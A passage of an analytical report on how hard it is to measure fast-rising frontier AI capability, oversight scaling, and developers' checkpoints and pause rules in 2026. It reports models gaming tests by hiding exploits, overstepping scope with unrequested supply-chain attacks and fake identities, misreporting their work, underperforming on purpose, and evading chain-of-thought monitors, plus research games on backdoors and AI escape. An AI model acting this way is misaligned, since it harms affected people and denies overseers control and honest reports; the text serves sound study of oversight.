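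METR records how long people need for a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. When a model can do nearly everything in the set, the estimate depends on a handful of the longest tasks. In May 2026 METR said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours for one model, Claude Opus 4.6. The top of that range is about 13 times the bottom, or nearly four doublings. Horizons had been doubling roughly every four months, so the range covered about fifteen months of progress.

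METR has since raised the ceiling with a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays another press report that recent models, including Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Adding longer tasks postpones the problem until models can complete those too.

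Task length is also a poor guide to which kinds of task a model can do. AISI points out that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, yet easily completes others that people find hard. METR's update included work that calls for judgement, and the models did poorly on it. Newsroom America reports that METR staff judged none of the evaluations designed by models to be useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A doubled time horizon may therefore barely improve the advice a board gets about a successor. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data published by OpenAI and Google that time horizons on the messy work inside those companies are far shorter than benchmarks imply. He says OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's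 chart would predict.

*Measured behaviour* is closest to what the directors fear. Testers count how often a system breaks a rule, exceeds its instructions or hides something. But these rates don't consistently rise or fall with capability. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that in AISI's cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. Judged by those figures alone, the three models hardly differ. The rates also depend heavily on the situations that testers think of, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it.

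These measures can also distort one another, so an apparent gain in capability could partly be a change in behaviour. When METR (2026) tried to measure Sol's time horizon, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same set-up. Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests, and in another task it extracted source code that gave away the answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated these attempts.

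### From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's move from Sol to Astra in the summer of 2026 is a good example because several organisations tested both models. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which a system must infer an unfamiliar rule from a few examples, the score rose from 92.5% to 95.0%. Although the gain was only 2.5 points, it eliminated a third of Sol's errors.

The harder ARC-AGI-3 leaves more room to measure improvement, but scores depend on the *harness*, the software through which a model receives a task and acts on it. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored 99.9% with a harness adapted to OpenAI's model and 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral one. If two models are tested with different harnesses, the difference in their scores may come from the harnesses.

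A hacking test gave the opposite impression from ARC-AGI-2. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted vulnerabilities, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Sol failed every time. Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12.

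Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the qualifications to this result: the models ran without safeguards, no human defenders responded, one important Windows protection was off, and an error in the network gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. These conditions made the test easier than attacking a real, well-defended network, but they don't explain why Astra always succeeded and Sol never did.

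AISI also tested whether the models would carry out *supply-chain attacks* without being asked. In these attacks, an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people rely on. AISI placed the models, with cyber safeguards off, in simulations of a security exercise where such targets were out of scope. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never completed an attack, while Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and Astra in 29.2%. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. It still occasionally completed attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to state plainly that only certain local systems were in scope.

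OpenAI's own tests suggest the opposite. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a *honeypot* test modelled on the Hugging Face incident. In a honeypot test, testers plant a tempting target to see whether a model will go for it. Sol tried to reach the forbidden targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none. (The launch announcement gives 48% for Sol on what seems to be a similar test.) In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

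| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 score | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| Completed runs of Zero Energy in which the model broke in (Mathur) | None | 11 of 11 |
| Simulated runs with a completed, unrequested supply-chain attack (Help Net Security) | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Honeypot tests in which the model tried to reach forbidden targets (OpenAI) | 56% | 0% |
| Refusals when testers tried to trick the model into harmful cyber work (OpenAI) | 59% | 91.5% |

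The step from Sol to Astra was small on ARC-AGI-2 and very large on Zero Energy, and the behavioural tests disagree on whether behaviour improved or worsened. Both sets of behavioural results may be correct. Completing a supply-chain attack takes skill as well as willingness, so some of the rise from 6.3% to 29.2% could come from attacks that Sol would have tried but failed to complete. OpenAI had also studied the Hugging Face incident and trained Astra to respect restrictions of that kind, while AISI was looking for a somewhat different failure. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caution to its detailed safety document, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

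OpenAI also found Astra harder to monitor than Sol through its chain of thought, a change that capability scores would not capture. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations and carry out some acts of sabotage without being detected. OpenAI notes that these findings come mostly from tests in which people told the model to evade monitoring, and that it saw no sign of reasoning in a hidden code. Even so, chain-of-thought monitoring became less effective at the same time as the model became much better at hacking.

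### Tests and evidence that no longer fit

A test can't measure how far apart two systems are if each scores either 0% or 100%. Zero Energy was too hard for Sol and too easy for Astra, so the success rate went from 0% to 100%. The board would learn that the new system had passed the threshold, but not by how much. When AISI ran GPT-6.2 Astra on the same network, the success rate couldn't rise any further, but runs were faster and cheaper. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for Astra, Help Net Security reports.

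A large jump makes this more likely, because a developer usually designs its tests around the system it has. A system halfway between Sol and Astra might have broken into Zero Energy in some runs and failed in others, and testers could have learned from the failures which obstacles still stopped it. Developers can write harder tests later. OpenAI did so when Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns known software flaws into working attacks. It built a replacement from 20 recently disclosed flaws, partly because the model might have seen ExploitBench's answers in training. But if a developer writes a test after training the new system, it has no earlier score to compare with unless it also runs the test on the old system.

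Testing can also become less secure as systems get stronger, because a sandbox that contained the last model may not contain one that is much better at breaking out. AISI disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and it later announced changes to the security of its tests.

Even if the tests still work, the old system's record may not predict the new system's conduct, though the directors will want to rely on it. For example, a company that ran its old system 50 times and saw no attack could be about 95% confident that the true attack rate was below 6%, but only for that system. GPT-5.5 completed no supply-chain attacks in AISI's simulations, but that record would have been a bad forecast of Astra, two models later. The result from Sol, the model in between, was the useful warning because it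 showed that the rate was no longer zero.

Sometimes the new system behaves in a way that the old records don't cover. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes took that as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that a human probably hadn't written the reply. A company could have used the same automated reply with Sol for months and found it harmless, then had Astra treat it as permission to attack.

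### Overseers who fall behind

New tests and records still need somebody to interpret them. *Scalable oversight* is the attempt to enable weaker overseers, whether people or AIs, to supervise stronger systems. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how the chance of success depends on the gap in capability between overseer and system. They modelled oversight as games between a "Guard", which tries to catch misbehaviour, and a "Houdini", which tries to get away with it, and had language models of different strengths play both roles.

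- In Mafia, a party game, one secret saboteur hides among five villagers, who discuss and vote on whom to eliminate.
- In Debate, two models argue opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a judge who can't see the source material picks the winner.
- In Backdoor Code, a model plants a hidden fault in a working program. The altered program must still pass its original tests, and the overseer has to decide whether something is wrong with it.
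- In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape over five simulated months while a monitoring AI tries to stop it. A separate model narrates and rules on the outcome.

From the results, Engels and colleagues calculated Elo ratings, the system that chess uses. Each model received one rating as Guard and another as Houdini in every game. If a Guard has rating G and a Houdini has rating H, the Guard's chance of winning is

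1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

A Guard with the same rating as its opponent wins 50% of the time, and one that trails by 400 points wins about 9% of the time. The paper measured general capability with a separate rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, and plotted skill at each game against general capability. It models the relationship as flat while a model is too weak to play properly, then as a rising line, then as flat again once the model has mastered the game.

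The slopes of the lines differed widely. In Mafia, both sides improved with general capability, but the villagers improved faster. In Debate and Wargames, stronger Guards did better while stronger Houdinis hardly improved, which is encouraging for oversight. Backdoor Code was the worrying case because extra capability helped the saboteur much more than the inspector. However, stronger saboteurs were better only at producing backdoors that worked, not at disguising them.

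When the stronger system leads by 400 points of general capability, the paper estimates that oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. These are the best available rates, and they already include any help from intermediate overseers. The Debate figure is close to chance, because a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time. The rates generally fall further as the gap widens.

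That help comes from a chain in which a trusted weak model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on up to the target. Each contest is more even than a direct one, but the Guards have to win them all. Engels and colleagues give a formula for this trade-off. The table below applies it to a gap of 800 points in general capability, with both sides gaining one point of skill at the game for each point of general capability. All the table's figures are illustrative.

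| If Guard and Houdini were equally capable overall (illustrative) | No intermediate overseer | One | Three | Seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Guard would lead by 600 points in the game | 24% | 58% | 68% | 65% |
| The Guard would lead by 200 points | 3% | 6% | 6% | 3% |
| They would be level | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.03% |

Intermediate overseers help a great deal when catching misbehaviour is inherently much easier than getting away with it, but when the two are equally hard, each added overseer makes oversight more likely to fail. Even in the favourable case, adding overseers eventually makes failure more likely, because each contest is another chance to fail. The formula leaves out errors that one generation passes on to the next. In the paper's estimates for Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the best number of stages rose as the capability gap grew. In Backdoor Code, two stages of oversight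 were best over a middle range of gaps, and a single stage was best beyond it.

This is qualified support for small steps, which should help the company catch faults that a slightly weaker checker can spot, such as wrong output from a program. Questions that are hard to check probably belong nearer the bottom of the table, because the stronger system can choose among many persuasive mistakes.

These numbers should be treated with caution. The strongest model had a Chatbot Arena rating of 1377 and the weakest 1103, a difference of 274 points, so every estimate for a 400-point gap extrapolates beyond the experiments. All the models date from early 2025 or before. The models schemed only because their prompts told them to, and Engels and colleagues tested each stage of oversight separately, then multiplied the results as if the stages were independent. They acknowledge the last two limitations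 and call the games simplified. The paper mainly offers developers a method, which they could repeat with their own models and forms of oversight before deciding how large the next step should be.

### Institutions on a slower clock

Outside the company, a jump can make sound plans obsolete before anyone revises them. In April 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on a small, weakly defended network. By December it was reporting that two models could break into a hardened network without human help. An organisation that reviews its cyber risks once a year would have completed at most one review in between. Engadget reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by advising organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

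The centre's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, also told organisations to deal with weaknesses in their systems within hours instead of days. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he acknowledged that only the urgency of his advice was new. His remark suggests that the institutions already knew what good protection looked like but lacked the time to put it in place.

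### Thresholds that stay sharp

The most serious objection to raising capability in steps is that some changes are abrupt no matter how carefully a developer approaches them. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, made the best-known case for this objection in a 2022 essay, *A central AI alignment problem*. He called the abrupt change a "sharp left turn".

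In Soares's account, training for many tasks eventually produces a system that reasons well in general. That ability carries over to unfamiliar situations because bad reasoning leads to failure in much the same way everywhere. Nothing comparable corrects the system's aims, so its capability spreads to new fields while its trained good behaviour may not, a danger that Pachocki also describes. Soares compares this with human evolution, in which natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce, but the intelligence that let people build rockets also let them invent contraception.

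If he is right, the methods that controlled every earlier system could fail just as the stakes rise. The company might take what looks like a small step, adding 5% more compute, and get a different kind of system. No earlier test would have revealed the change, as with the imagined flaw that stays hidden until level 8.

One reply is that abrupt results often come from gradual improvement. Suppose an attack takes 50 actions in a row and fails if any one of them fails. A system that gets each action right 90% of the time completes the attack in about 0.5% of attempts. At 99% per action it succeeds about 61% of the time, and at 99.9% about 95%. Testers who tracked only completed attacks would see a sudden leap that they could have predicted by measuring single actions. This might account for Zero Energy, though AISI reported that the Astra models also formed hypotheses and built their own tools,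 which it had not seen in any of its earlier test networks. The reply works only if testers know which component skills matter, and it doesn't show that a system's aims also change gradually.

Small steps also limit how far a company overshoots. If the danger begins just above level 6, a company that moves one level at a time reaches level 7 at most, where its confinement and monitoring are more likely to work than at level 12, which a company that jumps six levels could reach. Soares could answer that the developer controls compute rather than capability, and that once general reasoning appears, capability may rise very fast within a single training run. Testing snapshots of the model during training would reduce the jump in capability between tests, provided the testing kept pace with the run.

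Alignment may also carry over when capability jumps. Astra was far more capable than Sol and still did better on most of OpenAI's tests of alignment, which is the opposite of what a sharp left turn would look like. Supply-chain attacks did get worse, but they rose over successive models, from none to 6.3% to 29.2%, rather than appearing suddenly in a system that had behaved well until then.

This evidence counts against the claim that every dangerous change will be sudden. It counts much less against Soares, whose argument concerns systems that reason well in general. METR's results on designing evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments suggest that the models of late 2026 may not yet do so. The tests are also becoming less informative. Thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's findings that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as Astra on most alignment evaluations, but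 showed more signs of recognising that it was being evaluated and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. A system that had taken the sharp left turn and recognised the test could produce the same reassuring scores.

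## Staged deployment and checkpoints in practice

A developer whose model may recognise its tests still has to act on the results. It can use staged deployment to control who may use a finished system, and checkpoints to decide whether to continue developing one. The imagined board would be staging a deployment if it sold its new model to 200 companies first and to the public a month later. It would be using a checkpoint if it ordered the engineers to stop training until they had shown that the model could not leave its sandbox.

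Staged deployment mainly limits misuse and lets the developer learn from a small number of customers, but it can't prevent harm that a model causes during training. A checkpoint can prevent that harm, but it costs more because expensive machines may sit idle while rivals carry on. The word "pause" can mean that the developer has stopped building the model or only that it has stopped selling it, so it is worth checking which one an announcement means.

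### The five parts of a checkpoint

A checkpoint has five parts, and leaving any one of them vague weakens the rest.

1. What the developer measures. It could be the model's skill at hacking, how often it breaks rules, or how easily people can follow its reasoning.
2. The threshold, meaning the result, fixed before testing, at which the developer must act.
3. The standard of evidence, meaning how sure the developer must be, and of what. Suppose, for illustration, that tests leave the board 80% sure that a model is safe. The board would carry on under the rule "stop if the model is probably dangerous" and stop under the rule "carry on only if we are 99% sure that it is safe".
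4. Who decides. This may be the team that built the model, the directors or somebody outside the company.
5. What follows from failure. The developer might stop training, add safeguards, admit fewer customers or merely test again. If nothing follows, the checkpoint is only a report.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) specifies all five parts. It covers three kinds of dangerous capability: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the ability to speed up AI research itself. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat. In cybersecurity, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical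 systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

OpenAI tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, gives it the best tools available, and treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability, since attackers may find ways to get more out of it. If a model seems to underperform on purpose, the company is supposed to work around this or assume a cautious upper estimate of its ability. That works for a skill such as hacking, but it is much less clear how to make a cautious estimate of a model's dishonesty when it has behaved honestly in every test.

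OpenAI's standard of evidence is looser. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but OpenAI gives no figure for what is sufficient. A Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation, which senior management can approve or reject. A committee of the board oversees the decision.

OpenAI may not release a model that reaches the High threshold until it has adequate safeguards. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified which safeguards and security controls would meet a Critical standard, and it needs those protections during development as well as before release. When it published these rules in April 2025, OpenAI had no Critical model and expected to update the framework before it had one.

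### GPT-6 Astra meets the threshold

The Critical rule was first tested sixteen months later, after the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then decided case by case which work could resume. For two weeks it also suspended *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for doing tasks well, on its latest models intended for release.

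On 7 August OpenAI concluded from preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. From then on it required its strictest security for all work involving Astra and monitored the model whenever it used tools, not only in training and tests. Work that did not meet the new requirements had to stop, and a significant amount of it was still paused on 18 August. The largest planned training run was also on hold. OpenAI estimated that monitoring alone needed about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

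At this stage OpenAI applied a cautious standard of evidence, acting on a possible danger before it had established a real one. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* suggests this may have been the first time a leading developer publicly slowed a model specifically because of its cyber abilities.

It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its own rule. Some Astra training and testing continued inside the new controls. The rule permits this if the controls meet a Critical standard, but in mid-August OpenAI was still putting them in place, and it acknowledged that it needed a broader approach than the existing framework. Under a strict reading of "halt further development", OpenAI would have had to stop all development, while a looser reading allows work under adequate controls. OpenAI was free to decide which reading applied, and it chose the looser one.

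OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after introducing the new requirements, and formally designated Astra as Critical on 1 September. In assessments led by experts, the model had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI told the public in the same announcement that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. This left outsiders two days to object, though it was not improper, since OpenAI had been building the safeguards for weeks in the expectation that it would need them.

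OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, staging access by user and by ability. Businesses got access first so that they could deal with vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* adds that the first group was a limited set of organisations in an OpenAI access programme, with paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers to follow "in the coming days". OpenAI reserved the strongest cyber abilities for a small group of testers and planned to extend access later to people doing defensive work.

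One weakness of staging by ability is that the withheld skills are still in the model, behind trained refusals and filters, so a user who gets past those safeguards may be able to use them. Staging by user was weak in Astra's case because it left too little time between stages. GPT-2's release stages lasted months, but OpenAI planned to give Astra's first customers a head start of only days. That may be long enough to fix a few urgent vulnerabilities, but it is too short to learn how a model behaves over long use, so the first stage was unlikely to produce a reason to cancel the second.

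### A second stop, and a model that never shipped

On 20 September a research model in training gained limited access to the internet, which its environment should have prevented. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Training resumed on 1 October without internet access. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that during the pause, teams of AI agents tried to break out of the company's restricted environments, and OpenAI fixed the previously unknown flaws they found.

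This was a full checkpoint, because development stopped and OpenAI wanted evidence of containment before continuing. But an accident triggered it, rather than a threshold the company had set in advance. If the model's behavior had been subtler, or the monitors less alert, no rule would have required a stop.

The decision OpenAI announced later that month about GPT-6.1 Astra concerned only the model's release. Thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said that the model had done worse than GPT-6 Astra in two areas. She said it did not always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done, and that it continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools even where this might be unsafe. GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of the models whose training OpenAI had just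 paused, and the company hoped to train the same base model further and make later versions from it.

Altman said on CNBC that dropping the model was part of the normal course of business, since it would not have been good for users. That is plausible, and it makes the episode a mild test of OpenAI's restraint. Customers do not want an assistant that misreports its work, so OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons to drop the model. It would face a harder test if customers loved a model that failed a safety evaluation.

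*OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. It too met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, and it was the first model OpenAI released to the public at the High level for AI self-improvement. *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (Infobae, 2026) reports that the company tightened its default limits so much that the model is less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work.

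The evidence on honesty is less clear. Thezvi notes from OpenAI's safety document that the company found GPT-6.2 Astra more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports. That sounds close to one of the faults that had kept GPT-6.1 from release. GPT-6.2 Astra may well have had a milder form of it, but people outside the company can't tell how mild it had to be for release, because the 2025 framework sets no threshold for misreporting. Thezvi also thinks that unchanged scores on most other alignment tests amount to losing ground, since he expects the tests to become more misleading and aligning models to become harder.

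### What the written rules require

In late September, OpenAI also proposed a stricter standard of evidence in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, under which developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would amount to a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. Requiring one reverses the burden of proof, because the developer must argue convincingly for continuing before it does so, whereas a threshold rule lets it continue until a test reveals danger.

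The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists concrete proposals, including manual review of training data, penalties for models that cheat in training environments, and tamper-proof records of what agents do. Developers would also track whether a model recognises its tests, and block further progress if recognition reached a set level. This limit would be hard to apply because a model may recognise a test without showing it.

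Under the guidelines, staff would record their dissent before a run by describing how they imagine it could go wrong. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would all have to approve the run. Thezvi would add the board and some of the technical staff, so that one layer of management does not control the decision. More vetoes also stop more harmless work. If each approver wrongly blocked one safe run in ten, independently of the others, three approvers would block about 27% of safe runs and five would block about 41%.

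He also wants an attempted violation to count as an incident even if the safeguards stop it or the model gives up for tactical reasons, since the attempt reveals the model's aim. He doubts that doing everything on OpenAI's list properly would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, but he considers the full list far better than present practice.

OpenAI called full safety cases "aspirational" because each new level of capability brings complexity that aircraft and reactors do not have. By 18 November, it reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases as a process and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. This obligation applies only to OpenAI, which can revise it.

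Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, which Axios describes as dialling back the language. Anthropic no longer commits to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy centres on safety roadmaps and risk reports, so it obliges the company more to plan and assess risk than to stop.

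Shulman's worry that a voluntary pause gives influence to less careful companies is a reason for the change. But the exception applies when competition is closest, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners and most needs a rule. Anthropic also judges for itself whether its lead is significant.

OpenAI's framework also has an exception, which lets the company lower the safeguards it requires in a field if a rival releases a High or Critical system there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions are stricter than simply citing competition, but they could still let safeguards decline slowly if two companies each treated the other's latest release as the new baseline.

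The companies' actions in 2026 did not closely match their promises. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report that Anthropic delayed the *pre-training* of new advanced models, the long first stage in which they learn to predict text, by six weeks. Anthropic said the decision was unrelated to any security incident. It had made the weaker promise and delayed training without any evident obligation, while the company with the stronger promise continued some of its work on Astra. These cases suggest that written rules are a poor guide to what a company will do, though they remain useful because employees, journalists and courts can hold a company to them.

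### Harm before release

Rules about release can't prevent harm that happens before release. In 2026, models from several leading companies escaped from test environments or interfered with outside organisations' systems during training and testing. Every one of these incidents could have happened even if the developer had followed its release rules perfectly.

Employees also use a model before the public does, and often give it more access. IT之家 reports that OpenAI staff can let a model reach the wider internet and the company's internal messages, code and infrastructure. A misaligned model with that access could tamper with the safeguards or with the training of its successor, which a customer's copy could not do.

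The 2025 framework covers part of this gap. It applies to much stronger agents that only employees use, and it requires protection against misbehaviour by a model with High cyber capability before large-scale internal use. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI's document on compliance with AI laws, also counts severe harm from developing, storing and using a model among the risks it must consider, not just from deploying it.

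OpenAI's policy of 18 November goes further. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage, so even internal deployment has a checkpoint. During research, when OpenAI is least sure of a model's alignment, it relies mainly on confinement and monitoring. It has to rely more on alignment once staff and customers have the model. Infobae reports that OpenAI evaluated GPT-6.2 Astra's behaviour and improved the isolation of its research environments before more employees could use the model in Codex, the company's programming tool.

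A checkpoint inside a training run also has to work quickly. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the work if they could not establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour even if everyone kept to the schedule. The company has since built a system called Control Room, which stops a model's further output within 35 seconds of a command, according to IT之家. This speeds up only the last step if people must still decide to give the command. The September guidelines propose alerts that pause a run automatically, although these will also interrupt more harmless work.

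Thezvi quotes a more basic objection from Sean Heelan, a security researcher. Heelan thinks OpenAI assumes that reinforcement learning must continue, with as few incidents as the company can manage. He would first require a guarantee that training will not interfere with public infrastructure or other businesses, and leave the developer to work out how to train while meeting it. Thezvi would accept some expected damage if OpenAI could easily afford to pay for it and did pay, but considers damage without a clear limit very different. Heelan's standard might have stopped much of the frontier training of 2026. That is a serious drawback, but under OpenAI's standard outsiders bear the risk without having been asked for their consent.

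### Developers as judges of their own work

OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, judged its safeguards sufficient, decided when training could resume, and approved GPT-6.2 for release, all while competing with other developers. Bloomberg notes that GPT-6.2 Astra came out days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The evidence here doesn't show that either fact influenced the release, but outsiders may not be able to tell a hurried approval from a careful one.

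In a lawsuit described in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses OpenAI of putting growth and speed ahead of safety. He counts the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. These are one side's claims, and OpenAI's decisions to give up weeks of training and not to sell a finished model count against them. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, told Axios during the August slowdown that a temporary pause by one company would not be enough. He wants governments to immediately stop the creation of superhuman autonomous systems.

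OpenAI's answer to competitive pressure is a common standard. In an essay of 30 November, "People must remain in control of the future", Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before their models pass each of a series of capability thresholds. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews's *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, and that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. If everyone faced the same thresholds, a careful developer would lose less by pausing.

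To measure capability, OpenAI favours *perplexity*, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity is an awkward choice for a shared rule because, InfoCom reports, Pachocki admits that the scores are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its models' progress in perplexity, but the figures come from its internal code and outsiders cannot verify them. The company also leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would play. Of the five parts of a checkpoint, the proposal includes a measure and the subject of a first threshold, but not who decides or what happens after a failure.

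### Outside evaluators and legal powers

Independent evaluators can correct some of a developer's errors. OpenAI has signed agreements with four organisations, partly to meet a commitment to independent assessment under a voluntary White House accord. ITPro reports that the evaluators may get access to intermediate versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may question the engineers. Apollo Research will examine whether models could work covertly against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study models during training. Much of this work covers a period that a pre-release review would miss.

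An earlier pilot gives some idea of what such access can achieve. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI's own assessments relied on that monitoring. OpenAI said that it had since patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. Outside evaluators like these can inform OpenAI's decision and embarrass the company if it ignores them, but OpenAI still makes the decision.

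Governments have formal powers, but these mostly apply after a model is released. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to evaluate models, and it can demand access to a model or its source code (The Next Web, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, 2026). Insufficient documentation or an alert from the Commission's scientific panel can trigger an evaluation. Because the power applies only once a model is on the market, the Commission could not have delayed Astra's training or launch. It might still influence both indirectly if developers take more care in anticipation of an inspection.

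In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 lets developers give government agencies up to 30 days' access before a broad release. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or advance approval. Officials looked at Astra before its release and, according to Brockman, asked for no changes. The Next Web points out that this was less reassuring than it sounded, because the release did not need the officials' approval.

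Florida's attorney general has asked a court for an emergency order to halt ChatGPT's development until it has safeguards that third parties approve, according to thezvi, who is unsure whether the case has merit. Such an order would create a checkpoint judged by third parties rather than the developer, with a legal consequence for failure. It would apply to only one company, so rivals could continue development.

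Illinois will introduce audits in 2028. OpenAI prepared three versions of Astra between September and November 2026 and released two. At that pace, the models and the methods of containing them may have changed many times before the audits begin. A board that wanted an outside check sooner would have to arrange it by contract. The contract could give an evaluator the right to stop a training run, and make that right difficult for the company to withdraw when a run was going well.

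## What a moderately capable adviser could contribute

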